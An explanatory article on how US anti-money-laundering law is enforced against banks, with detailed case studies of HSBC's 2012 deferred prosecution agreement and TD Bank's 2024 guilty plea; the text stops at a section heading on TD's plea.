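# Landmark anti-money-laundering enforcement cases and what the penalties achieved

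## How money-laundering rules are enforced against financial firms

Money laundering means handling criminal proceeds in a way that hides where they came from. A drug trafficker may have other people deposit cash in bank accounts, move the money through a series of companies, and then use it to buy property. Most such schemes need a bank or another financial firm at some point, so the United States makes these firms responsible for much of the work of detecting them. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended many times, banks must know who their customers are, monitor their transactions, and report activity that looks criminal. Other businesses that move money, including cryptocurrency exchanges, now have similar duties.

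HSBC in 2012, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023, TD Bank in 2024 and Bank of America in October 2026 each agreed to pay more than a billion dollars for neglecting these duties, and some smaller institutions went out of business. The penalties' effect on firms' behavior is much less clear. That question has begun to matter outside finance, because some proposals for governing AI would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify account holders.

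### What a bank must do

The central duty is to run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the BSA, set out the legal requirements in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America. A bank needs written policies and controls, independent testing of them, a named person in charge of day-to-day compliance, training for the relevant staff, and procedures for customer due diligence. Customer due diligence covers much of what people mean by "know your customer" (KYC). The bank has to understand what an account is for, build a risk profile from that, and keep comparing the customer's activity with the profile. A bakery's profile would fit daily cash deposits of a few thousand dollars, but not large wires from an unknown company abroad.

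When a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN proposed changes to this duty on 17 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the proposal would make permanent an existing exemption that lets a bank skip identifying and verifying the owners again each time the company opens another account. It would also specify which details the bank must collect about each owner and confirm that the bank may ask for more.

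A US bank must run separate checks on correspondent accounts, which are accounts it holds for foreign banks. A foreign bank's customers can make dollar payments through such an account, and the US bank has usually never met them. The US bank has to assess the foreign bank instead. It looks at the foreign bank's business, its AML record, how well its home country supervises it, and whether the transactions match the account's stated purpose.

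Banks file two kinds of report with the Treasury. A currency transaction report is almost automatic, since the bank must file one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, suspicious or not, and record who carried out the transaction. A suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. As FinCEN summarises the rule, a bank must file when transactions come to at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to dodge the BSA's reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts. Because the rule includes "has reason to suspect", a bank that never looked at an alarming pattern can still have broken it.

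Regulators have proposed changing parts of this system. FinCEN and three other agencies issued a joint proposal on AML programmes in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching one in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks would put their resources where the risk is highest. The Federal Reserve would aim supervision and enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures rather than at "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Neither proposal was final as of late October.

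### Who can punish a failure

Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges. It can seek fines and forfeitures, and as part of a settlement it can make the firm hire a monitor, an outside person or firm that tests the company's compliance and reports to the authorities. Its Bank Integrity Unit had imposed more than $25 billion in penalties between 2010 and October 2024, for sanctions and other offences as well as BSA violations, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). (The IRS is the federal tax authority, and its criminal investigators worked on that case.)

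FinCEN has overall authority for civil enforcement of the BSA and can impose civil penalties on firms and on individuals. It leaves most routine examination of banks to the agencies that already supervise them. The Treasury can also use a Section 311 measure to cut a foreign institution off from correspondent banking in the United States.

National banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines them under authority delegated from FinCEN and also has its own enforcement powers under banking law. In October 2026, for example, the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million and American Express $350 million, and issued a cease-and-desist order against American Express's bank (Newsroom America, *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M*, 2026). That month it also issued prohibition orders, which bar a person from working in banking, against two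 bank workers for embezzlement. One was a vault teller in Cincinnati whose bank lost about $292,000, but the OCC can seek the same order against an executive.

The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks and the US operations of foreign ones. In the American Express case, the OCC fined the bank, while the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against its parent companies, American Express Co. and American Express Travel Related Services Co., as MLex reported in *Amex Bank fined $350 million by US OCC*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises most other state banks, and the National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions.

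The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions, which are a separate body of law. A bank can breach sanctions by processing a single, otherwise lawful payment for a person on OFAC's list, and OFAC can penalise it without showing intent. State authorities also have enforcement powers. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, licenses banks and cryptocurrency firms, and can fine them under state law and revoke their licences.

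### Failure, laundering and intent

A bank can violate the BSA even if no criminal money passes through it. If nobody tests the controls, or the monitoring software doesn't cover whole classes of payment, the bank's programme is deficient, which is itself a violation. To prove the separate crime of money laundering, prosecutors broadly have to show that someone moved money knowing that it came from crime, and did so to conceal its origin or to further the crime.

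The TD Bank case involved both control failures and money laundering. According to the IRS, the bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that covered an inadequate AML programme, inaccurate currency transaction reports and money laundering. Its US holding company pleaded guilty only to causing the programme and reporting failures. Attorney General Merrick Garland said TD Bank was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. So when news stories say that a bank "laundered money for cartels", the legal violation was often only a failure to maintain controls that might have caught the launderers.

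The maximum civil penalty under the BSA depends on intent. Before adjustment for inflation, the limit is $500 for a negligent violation, with up to $50,000 more for a pattern of negligence, which are trivial sums for a large bank. The limits for wilful violations are far higher, and because a programme failure counts as a new violation every day it continues, one that lasts several years can lead to a very large penalty.

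To establish that a bank "wilfully" violated the BSA in a civil case, FinCEN need only show reckless disregard or wilful blindness. It does not have to prove that anybody at the bank knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. In a criminal case, prosecutors generally do have to prove knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. Bank of America admitted in October 2026 that it had wilfully violated the BSA, but only in the civil sense, as a footnote in the order states.

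### Forms of resolution

Very few of these cases go to trial. The rest end in one or more settlements or orders, the mildest of which are not made public. Examiners who find a weakness usually report it to the bank's management and board and set a deadline for fixing it. These findings are confidential, so a bank may accumulate them for years before its investors or customers learn of any problem.

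The next step is a consent order, a public and binding regulatory order that the firm accepts without a trial. The OCC's *Consent Order* with Bank of America, from December 2024, opens with the agency's stated intention to begin cease-and-desist proceedings, which the bank chose not to contest. The OCC (2024) announced the same document as a cease-and-desist order, so the two terms overlap in practice. The bank had to hire an independent consultant and review whether it had reported all suspicious activity, but it paid no penalty and neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024).

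Orders of this kind give a bank's board specific duties. Under the one described in Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026), the board must send the OCC written progress reports every quarter and oversee a new risk assessment, stronger testing and a qualified compliance officer. A formal agreement is similar but usually a little milder. In one that Orrick (2025) summarised, the bank paid no penalty but now needs the OCC's approval before it appoints directors or senior executives.

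An order stays in force until the regulator ends it. The OCC (2026) ends an order when the bank has complied with every article, when it considers the unmet articles outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new order. The end of an order therefore does not prove that the bank has fixed its problems.

A civil money penalty is a fine that requires no criminal charge and results in no conviction. An agency can impose it alongside a consent order or as part of one, as FinCEN did with Bank of America. The OCC fined the bank $750 million less than two years after its 2024 order, which carried no fine. The OCC cited two regulations, one on AML programmes and the other on SARs, in its release, which Crowdfund Insider reprinted as *OCC Imposes $750 Million Assessment Against Bank Of America* (2026).

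Cases brought by the Justice Department are criminal, but they do not necessarily end in a conviction. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges, and the firm agrees to cooperate, fix the problems and usually pay money. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges but put the case on hold, often for several years. They drop the charges if the firm meets the conditions. Otherwise they can prosecute, typically using a statement of facts that the firm has already accepted as true.

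A bank that pleads guilty admits the crime in court and is convicted, which has legal consequences that a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is designed to avoid. The last step is revoking the bank's charter, the licence it needs to operate. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering, federal law requires the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to open proceedings on whether to revoke its charter.

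This order of severity is only rough. A billion-dollar civil penalty with an admission may well be more severe than a non-prosecution agreement with a small payment. The authorities also do not move up through these actions one at a time. TD Bank pleaded guilty on the same day that it settled separately with the Federal Reserve, the OCC and FinCEN.

### Fines, forfeitures and credits

The payments that newspapers tend to call fines fall into different legal categories. A criminal fine punishes an offence. Forfeiture takes property connected with the offence, such as money that launderers moved through a firm's accounts, so its size depends on what the government can trace to the crime. An agency can impose a civil penalty itself, without a criminal case. TD Bank's payment to the Justice Department combined a criminal fine of about $1,434.5 million with a forfeiture of about $452.4 million,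 for a total of about $1,886.9 million.

Several agencies often punish a firm for the same conduct, and they commonly agree to count money it pays to one towards what it owes another, a practice called crediting. Since 2018, a Justice Department policy against "piling on" has encouraged the department's lawyers to coordinate penalties in this way. The IRS reported that in the TD Bank case, the department credited $123.5 million of the forfeiture towards the bank's settlement with the Federal Reserve.

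Adding up the penalties that agencies announce can overstate what a firm owes, because one agency may credit another's penalty against its own. On 13 October 2026, FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion against Bank of America, the OCC assessed $750 million, and OFAC settled for $11.6 million. FinCEN credited the OCC's entire $750 million against its own penalty, as MLex reported in *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, which leaves $450 million due under FinCEN's order. The OFAC settlement concerned sanctions and was separate.

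| Agency | Assessed ($ million) | Credit for the OCC penalty ($ million) | Left to pay ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FinCEN | 1,200.0 | 750.0 | 450.0 |
| OCC | 750.0 | none | 750.0 |
| OFAC | 11.6 | none | 11.6 |
| Total | 1,961.6 | 750.0 | 1,211.6 |

The U.S. Treasury accordingly gave the total as "more than $1.21 billion". Newsroom America used the correct figure on the afternoon of the announcement, in the headline *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). Less than two hours later it published a longer version as *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026), a headline that leaves out the credit mentioned in the article's own text. Kassy Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* supports the lower total, reporting that the bank expected a charge of $1.2 billion against its third-quarter results, about 17 cents a share, with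 no tax deduction.

Penalty totals can be misleading to compare because some combine penalties from several agencies. *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, ranked the penalty third in Treasury history, behind settlements of roughly $4 billion with Binance and $3 billion with TD Bank. But the Justice Department, which is not part of the Treasury, accounted for almost $1.9 billion of the TD Bank total. Treasury's own penalties on the two banks were therefore much closer in size than the reported totals.

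## HSBC 2012: a record payment and no conviction

In December 2012 HSBC, a London-based bank with about 6,900 offices in more than 80 countries, agreed to pay US authorities $1.92 billion. That was a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. HSBC admitted breaking the Bank Secrecy Act and US sanctions law. Prosecutors filed four felony charges, suspended them for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement, and then dropped them, so the case produced no conviction. Critics said HSBC was "too big to jail".

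### What HSBC admitted

The fullest account of the case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate. It concerns HSBC Bank USA, HSBC Mexico, and HSBC Holdings, the London parent company that controlled both. The group had bought HSBC Mexico, then called Bital, in 2002. The Mexican bank had a correspondent account with HSBC Bank USA and sold it surplus dollar notes.

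From 2003 to 2006, HSBC's American bank operated under a written agreement with US regulators that required it to improve its customer profiles and its monitoring of wire transfers. Its criminal violations of the Bank Secrecy Act ran from 2006, when regulators lifted the agreement, to 2010.

Much of the trouble came from Mexico's risk rating. The American bank rated every country as standard, medium, cautionary or high risk, and its software selected wire transfers for review partly by the rating of the customer's country. The bank knowingly set the software to skip customers in standard-risk and medium-risk countries unless staff had separately marked a customer as high risk. It gave Mexico the lowest rating, standard, until May 2009, although the US State Department had named the country a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering as early as March 2000. As a result, more than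 316,000 wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, went through without automated review between 2006 and May 2009.

HSBC's American bank could have found some of the risks by examining HSBC Mexico. Its duty to check foreign banks with correspondent accounts covered sister companies, but its own manuals exempted them. In January 2006 HSBC Mexico's auditors checked a sample of its dollar accounts nominally held in the Cayman Islands and found that more than half lacked proper customer information. HSBC Mexico had about 1,500 of these Cayman accounts then and 35,000 by 2008. In December 2008 about 675 accounts at HSBC Mexico were awaiting closure on suspicion of money laundering, and all were still open the next year. Senior executives in London knew that HSBC Mexico had serious problems, but the American bank's top compliance officer learned of them only in 2010. When she asked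 why she had not been told, the group's head of compliance said that HSBC does not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

A second gap was in the handling of physical cash. The American bank's Banknotes business bought surplus dollar notes from banks around the world and shipped them back to the Federal Reserve. In April 2006 FinCEN warned banks that traffickers were smuggling drug cash into Mexico and returning it to the United States through Mexican financial institutions. That July, Banknotes stopped its regular monthly monitoring of HSBC affiliates. From then until December 2008 it bought more than $9.4 billion in notes from HSBC Mexico, including $4.1 billion in 2008. Early in 2008, Mexican officials had told HSBC Mexico's chief executive about a recording in which a drug lord said HSBC Mexico was the place to launder money. HSBC Mexico stopped accepting dollar cash at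 its branches only after regulators went to the group's chief executive in November 2008.

The compliance unit was far too small for the work. In 2007 senior executives froze its staffing to cut costs and raise the bank's return on equity, and the bank did not replace its departing AML director. By March 2008 four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts about suspicious wires each month, more than 150 per person every working day. In Banknotes, one or two compliance officers covered 500 to 600 customers. By 2012 about 430 people were reviewing the bank's wire alerts.

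Traffickers moved at least $881 million in drug proceeds through the American bank, including money from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel and Colombia's Norte del Valle cartel. Much of it passed through a scheme called the Black Market Peso Exchange. A cartel smuggled dollars from US drug sales into Mexico and deposited them at HSBC Mexico, sometimes in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. A broker bought the dollars at a discount and paid the cartel in pesos that belonged to Colombian businesspeople. The broker then wired the dollars to US exporters, who shipped ordinary goods to those businesspeople in Colombia, so the wires looked like payments for trade. Federal agents uncovered the scheme by following wires from HSBC Mexico into undercover accounts.

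HSBC Mexico wired $670 billion through the American bank without automated review, and most of that was presumably legitimate. Investigators linked $881 million to drugs, an amount equal to about 0.13 per cent of the unreviewed wires. That amount is a minimum, and the bank could not estimate how much more there was because it had not monitored the payments. News coverage sometimes confuses the two figures.

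The sanctions offences were more deliberate. US banks use software to stop payments that contain names on OFAC's list. Employees of HSBC's European arm deleted the names of sanctioned banks by hand before sending payments on to New York. Some of the sanctioned banks prompted them with notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". HSBC also used "cover payments", in which a full message went to the recipient's bank while the money moved through New York under a second message that did not have to name the original sender. The group's head of compliance recognised in 2003 that altering messages could lead to a sanctions case and ordered a halt, but granted extensions that let the practice continue until 2006.

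HSBC's own review found about $660 million in prohibited payments from 2000 to 2006: $250 million involving Burma, $183 million Iran, $169 million Sudan, $30 million Cuba and $28 million Libya. Its staff disguised these payments. They also disguised about $20 billion in Iranian payments that an exemption would otherwise have allowed, which prevented US banks from checking whether the exemption applied.

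### The five-year agreement

Two of the four charges were against the American bank, for wilfully failing to maintain an effective AML programme and wilfully failing to conduct due diligence on foreign correspondent accounts. The other two concerned sanctions. Prosecutors did not charge HSBC with money laundering.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* calculates HSBC's $1.256 billion forfeiture as the sum of $881 million in traced drug money and $375 million for sanctions violations. HSBC also paid $665 million in civil penalties to the OCC and the Federal Reserve. FinCEN issued a $500 million penalty in an *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012), which the OCC payment satisfied. The forfeiture satisfied the settlement with OFAC. The amounts below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*.

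| Agency | Assessed ($ million) | Satisfied by another payment ($ million) | Left to pay ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Justice Department (forfeiture) | 1,256 | none | 1,256 |
| OCC | 500 | none | 500 |
| Federal Reserve | 165 | none | 165 |
| FinCEN | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| OFAC | 375 | 375 | 0 |
| Total | 2,796 | 875 | 1,921 |

HSBC had to hire a monitor for five years, and the Justice Department could reject any candidate it proposed. The group promised to hold all its affiliates to at least US AML standards and to review every customer file, at an estimated cost of $700 million for the first phase. It also agreed to defer part of its most senior officers' bonuses while the agreement lasted, and a senior executive who failed to meet compliance standards could lose a whole year's bonus. HSBC's American bank had already clawed back bonuses from some senior officers.

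The Justice Department alone would decide whether HSBC had broken the agreement. The agreement gave no protection to individual employees.

Many of the reforms listed in the agreement were already in place when HSBC signed it. HSBC's American bank had 92 full-time AML employees in January 2010 and about 880 in May 2012. It spent $244 million on AML in 2011, roughly nine times what it had spent in 2009. It had closed the Banknotes business and ended 109 correspondent relationships, and 18 of the group's 21 most senior officers had taken up their posts since the start of 2011. The $1.92 billion payment came too late to explain these changes. They were probably a response to pressure from the authorities, since the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued cease-and-desist orders in October 2010 and the criminal investigation was under way.

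### Why prosecutors did not seek a conviction

Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced the settlement. His prepared remarks, *Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the HSBC Press Conference*, focused on how serious the conduct was and gave no reason for sparing the bank a conviction, but he gave reporters one that day. "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. He added that prosecutors did not want to cause "a systemic effect on the economy".

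*Too Big to Jail*, a July 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, drew on internal Treasury emails from 2012. On 4 September that year, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering asking HSBC to plead guilty to BSA violations. A Treasury email three days later referred to the section's "internal recommendation" that the department seek the plea.

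On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, copying the US Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble to others, and complained that British banks were facing higher settlements than American ones. On a call the next day, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, told US agencies that even the threat of HSBC losing its US charter could cause a "global financial disaster", though its staff did not specifically argue against prosecution. Justice Department officials on the call said their leaders were "very strongly considering" prosecution but first wanted to understand the consequences.

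On 7 November Breuer and Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC executives and offered them a DPA. Treasury officials understood that the terms were "take-it-or-leave-it" and that Holder wanted the deal finished within a week. It took until 11 December, and HSBC won some changes. Under the first draft, executives with a failing compliance score would lose the year's bonus. The final version applied only to senior executives and said that failure "could" cost them the bonus. The hurry also affected OFAC, which had not finished examining HSBC's sanctions violations. One official wrote that the agency would frame its case to arrive at the $375 million prosecutors had already proposed.

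The committee staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled the recommendation because they feared for the financial system. The emails are better evidence of the sequence of events than of the motive. Treasury officials were describing the deliberations of another department, which never handed over its own records. None of the quoted emails includes an explanation from Holder or Breuer. Republican staff also wrote the report while investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee did not formally adopt it. Still, the staff's explanation fits what both men said in public.

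Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them", because of warnings that charges could harm the national or even the world economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that people had misconstrued this. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and the department would bring any case that it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The staff report accused Holder of misleading Congress. Proof was not the obstacle with HSBC, since the Statement of Facts, which both sides had agreed to, states that the department would prove its allegations beyond a reasonable doubt at trial.

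It is less clear how well anyone had measured the danger of prosecuting HSBC. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified in March 2013 that the Justice Department had asked for guidance on how a criminal case might affect the financial system. Treasury replied that it could not offer "any meaningful assessment". Much of the fear concerned HSBC's US charter. Banking Day's *HSBC escaped criminal charges because of stability fears* summarises a New York Times report that a money-laundering indictment or guilty plea would amount to a "death sentence" for the bank. But prosecutors were considering a plea to BSA violations, and the OCC had told them only that such a plea would require its head to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. OCC staff could not rule out a hearing. The risk to the bank was therefore real, but regulators had some control over it.

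### The case against the decision, and for it

William Black, a former banking regulator, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "mind-boggling" to allow "this kind of impunity". The committee staff objected to a justice system with one set of rules for the largest banks and another for everyone else. HSBC's shareholders paid for the settlement, about 11% of the previous year's profit, and no HSBC executive faced charges.

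Critics can also argue that the decision weakened the DPA itself, which relied on the threat that prosecutors would revive the charges if HSBC misbehaved. If a conviction was too dangerous for the world economy in 2012, it would probably have been too dangerous in 2015 as well, and HSBC's managers could work that out. A bank that expects its size to protect it has less to fear from breaking a future agreement.

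Defenders reply that prosecutors are supposed to weigh harm to bystanders. A former Justice Department prosecutor argued this in Cadwalader's *The HSBC DPA* (2013), citing the many factors the department considers before charging a company. The usual example of such harm is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002. Thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later. HSBC was far larger and held other banks' money.

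The DPA also gave the government an outside monitor and commitments covering HSBC's operations worldwide, which a fine after a trial might not have. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee had run its own investigation of HSBC, praised the settlement as a "powerful wake-up call" to multinational banks. The settlement's terms are a strong argument for the reforms, but they do less to justify avoiding a conviction, because a guilty plea can include a monitor and similar commitments. Whether HSBC could have survived a plea remains unknown because prosecutors chose not to seek one.

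### Judge Gleeson's approval

Because criminal defendants have a right to a speedy trial, the DPA still needed a judge to suspend the trial deadline. HSBC and prosecutors asked the federal court in Brooklyn to do so for five years, but argued that Judge John Gleeson had no power to approve or reject the agreement's terms.

Gleeson disagreed. In an order of 1 July 2013, which American Banker's *HSBC Judge Approves $1.9 Billion Accord on Money Laundering* quotes, he wrote that a pending criminal case "is not window dressing" and that the court was not "a potted plant". He accepted that the rules on plea bargains did not apply. He relied instead on the court's general power to supervise criminal cases, as Ifrah Law's *Judge Declares He’s Not Potted Plant, Asserts Right to Supervise Deferred Prosecution* explains. The two sides had brought their agreement before the court by filing charges, and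 Gleeson thought a judge should be able to refuse to lend the court's authority to something improper. He called this use of the power "novel", according to Paul, Weiss' *US District Court Applies Supervisory Authority Over Criminal Proceedings*. Courts had rarely intervened in DPAs until then, although prosecutors had made 63 of them since 2010.

Judge Gleeson then approved the deal without hesitation. He acknowledged the heavy public criticism, but held that the choice to prosecute or not belonged to the executive branch and that judges should give it great deference. He also found that the agreement already secured much of what a conviction could have achieved. His approval therefore meant that the terms were acceptable, but it did not settle whether prosecutors should have insisted on a guilty plea.

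Gleeson attached the condition that the government send him the monitor's reports every quarter, according to JD Supra's *Second Circuit Limits District Courts*. The arrangement ended after a member of the public asked the court in November 2015 to see the monitor's report. On 12 July 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that judges have no authority to supervise how a DPA is carried out unless there is some sign of impropriety. Their role in approving one is to check that it is genuine and not a way around the speedy-trial rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds that U.S. Deferred Prosecution Agreements Are Not Subject to* (2017). The report stayed sealed, and only the Justice Department could decide whether HSBC had kept its promises.

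### HSBC after the agreement

The DPA expired in December 2017, and the department moved to dismiss the charges. By then HSBC had spent billions of dollars on new technology and employed more than 6,000 compliance staff, according to BloombergQuint's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017), although the monitor had earlier met resistance from some senior managers. The dismissal suggests that prosecutors saw no breach they wanted to act on, but outsiders could not check that judgement without the monitor's reports. Staff numbers and budgets measure effort, and a bank can spend heavily on monitoring that still misses criminal money.

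HSBC signed another DPA a month later, this time over currency trading. Its traders had used confidential information about two clients' planned currency deals to trade ahead of them, earning the bank $46.4 million. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018), HSBC paid a $63.1 million penalty and gave up $38.4 million in profits from one of the deals. The trades took place in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement, so they don't show that HSBC went back to its old ways after signing it. The bank's behaviour during the investigation is better evidence of whether it had changed. Prosecutors found its early cooperation "deficient in certain respects", including late documents and an unsatisfactory internal inquiry. HSBC then replaced its lead lawyers and cooperated better. Prosecutors gave it a 15% discount on the penalty despite the early problems and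 did not require a monitor.

The tax case against HSBC's Swiss private bank also provides little evidence about HSBC's conduct after 2012. In 2019 the bank agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice to pay $192.35 million for helping American clients hide money from the tax authorities, mostly in the decade before 2011. It was the group's third deferred prosecution agreement in seven years, which suggests that prosecutors were still willing to offer another after the earlier ones.

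The FinCEN Files are more direct evidence about the years of the agreement. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on thousands of leaked suspicious activity reports from many banks. Some of these reports showed that in 2013 and 2014 HSBC had moved money to Hong Kong for WCM777, a fraudulent investment scheme, after its own staff had reported suspicions about it. The scheme took about $80 million from investors. HSBC responded that it had met its legal duty to report.

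The leaked documents show that HSBC's staff had noticed the payments and reported them to the authorities, which the American bank had often failed to do before 2010, but the money kept moving. A suspicious activity report does not by itself require a bank to stop a payment or close an account, so HSBC could comply with the reporting rule while fraudsters went on using the bank. The leaked reports were a small, unrepresentative selection, so they cannot show whether such cases had become rarer.

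A British fine provides the clearest evidence that HSBC had not fully fixed its controls. In December 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC Bank plc £63.9 million for weaknesses in its automated transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. The bank had failed to check properly whether its software looked for the relevant risks, to test and update the settings that triggered alerts, and to make sure that the data were complete and accurate. HSBC did not dispute the findings and received a 30% discount for settling. The fine concerned British systems, and the regulator acknowledged that HSBC had undertaken a large programme to improve its controls. But the period covered by the fine included all five years of the US agreement, during which HSBC had a monitor and had promised to bring its affiliates worldwide up to American standards.

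## TD Bank 2024: a guilty plea instead of a deferred prosecution

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, and its US holding company pleaded guilty to federal crimes. TD Bank belongs to Toronto-Dominion Bank of Canada and has more than 1,100 branches along the US east coast. Investigators had traced about $671 million in suspected criminal money through TD. They had traced more through HSBC, $881 million, but HSBC avoided a conviction in 2012 through a deferred prosecution agreement.

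### A flat budget and a mostly unmonitored bank

TD admitted its failures in a statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice attached to both plea agreements. Senior executives expected every department, including anti-money-laundering (AML), to keep its budget the same each year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US AML programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the group's chief AML officer wrote to the executive responsible for his budget about a "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget hardly changed. The chief AML officer and the officer in charge of US compliance both listed working within the flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

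A bank of this size depends on software that tests transactions against a set of rules, which TD called scenarios, and alerts an analyst when one matches. From about 2011 TD did not run domestic automated clearing house payments, which include most payroll deposits and automatic bill payments, through this software. TD also left out most cheques and all transfers between TD accounts. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024 the software did not check 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth about $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, so these figures do not show how much criminal money went unchecked.

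TD added no new screening rules between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. It introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017 but screened none of the payments until March 2020. That August, it added them to two rules designed for wire transfers, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules could almost never produce an alert.

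Analysts could not keep up even with the alerts they had, and in 2018 more than 70,000 were waiting for review, according to FinCEN. In 2019, when a senior executive called the programme's state "really concerning", the global head of AML responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". During these backlogs TD filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) late, on transactions worth over $500 million. TD took nearly four months on average to close an account, and between 2018 and 2021 customers it had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion.

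Employees joked about the bank's weak defenses against money laundering. In October 2021, one of the group's AML technologists asked a colleague what "the bad guys" had to say about the bank, and the colleague replied, "Easy target".

### One network, from the counter to the money's exit

Da Ying Sze tried many financial institutions and said he took most of his business to TD because it had by far the most permissive procedures. He and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021.

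The network collected cash from drug dealing and other crimes. Associates set up shell companies, some supposedly in the clothing trade, and opened TD accounts in the companies' names. Sze then took the cash to the counter himself, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. The account's owner sometimes sat in the background. At least once, the owner was absent, and Sze showed the teller a photo of the owner's identification on his phone.

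On 21 July 2020 Sze carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan and a $290,000 one at another branch, and bought 14 official cheques. The bank guarantees an official cheque, so Sze could turn cash into a payment that looked legitimate elsewhere. Until April 2021 TD also let customers buy these cheques with cash they had never deposited, which kept the transaction off their account statements. The network sent other money out by ordinary cheque and by wire, including to Hong Kong, and generally emptied the accounts as soon as it had filled them.

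TD should have named Sze in its currency transaction reports because he was handing over the cash. But its system filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees regularly named nobody else. TD filed 564 reports, covering $412.9 million, that did not identify him as the person making the transaction. Sze gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

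Many TD Bank employees objected. In January 2020 a branch employee reported that a group depositing very large amounts of cash might be laundering money. That August one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Late that year a third manager told his superiors that his tellers were no longer comfortable handling the transactions. In February 2021 an employee noticed that the group had bought more than $1 million of official cheques with cash in one day, and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague answered, "Oh it 100% is."

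The unit that received such reports was short of staff and wanted branches to send fewer. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the unit tell branches to stop reporting customers it already knew about, including Sze's network. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. The officer in charge of US compliance also received monthly figures that highlighted Sze's companies. Two of the companies had bought $8.5 million of official cheques in the period covered by the February 2020 report, almost all with cash. The officer did not read the figures carefully and asked to receive them quarterly instead.

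Automated monitoring might have made up for some of this, but in 2011 TD had switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. One of those rules would have produced 271 alerts on Sze's business accounts. TD eventually filed SARs on about 70% of the network's activity, but FinCEN found that only six listed Sze as a subject. After investigators told TD that Sze was conducting the transactions in person, the bank took almost two years to correct any of the SARs. Sze pleaded guilty in 2022 to charges covering $653 million at several institutions.

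### What TD pleaded to

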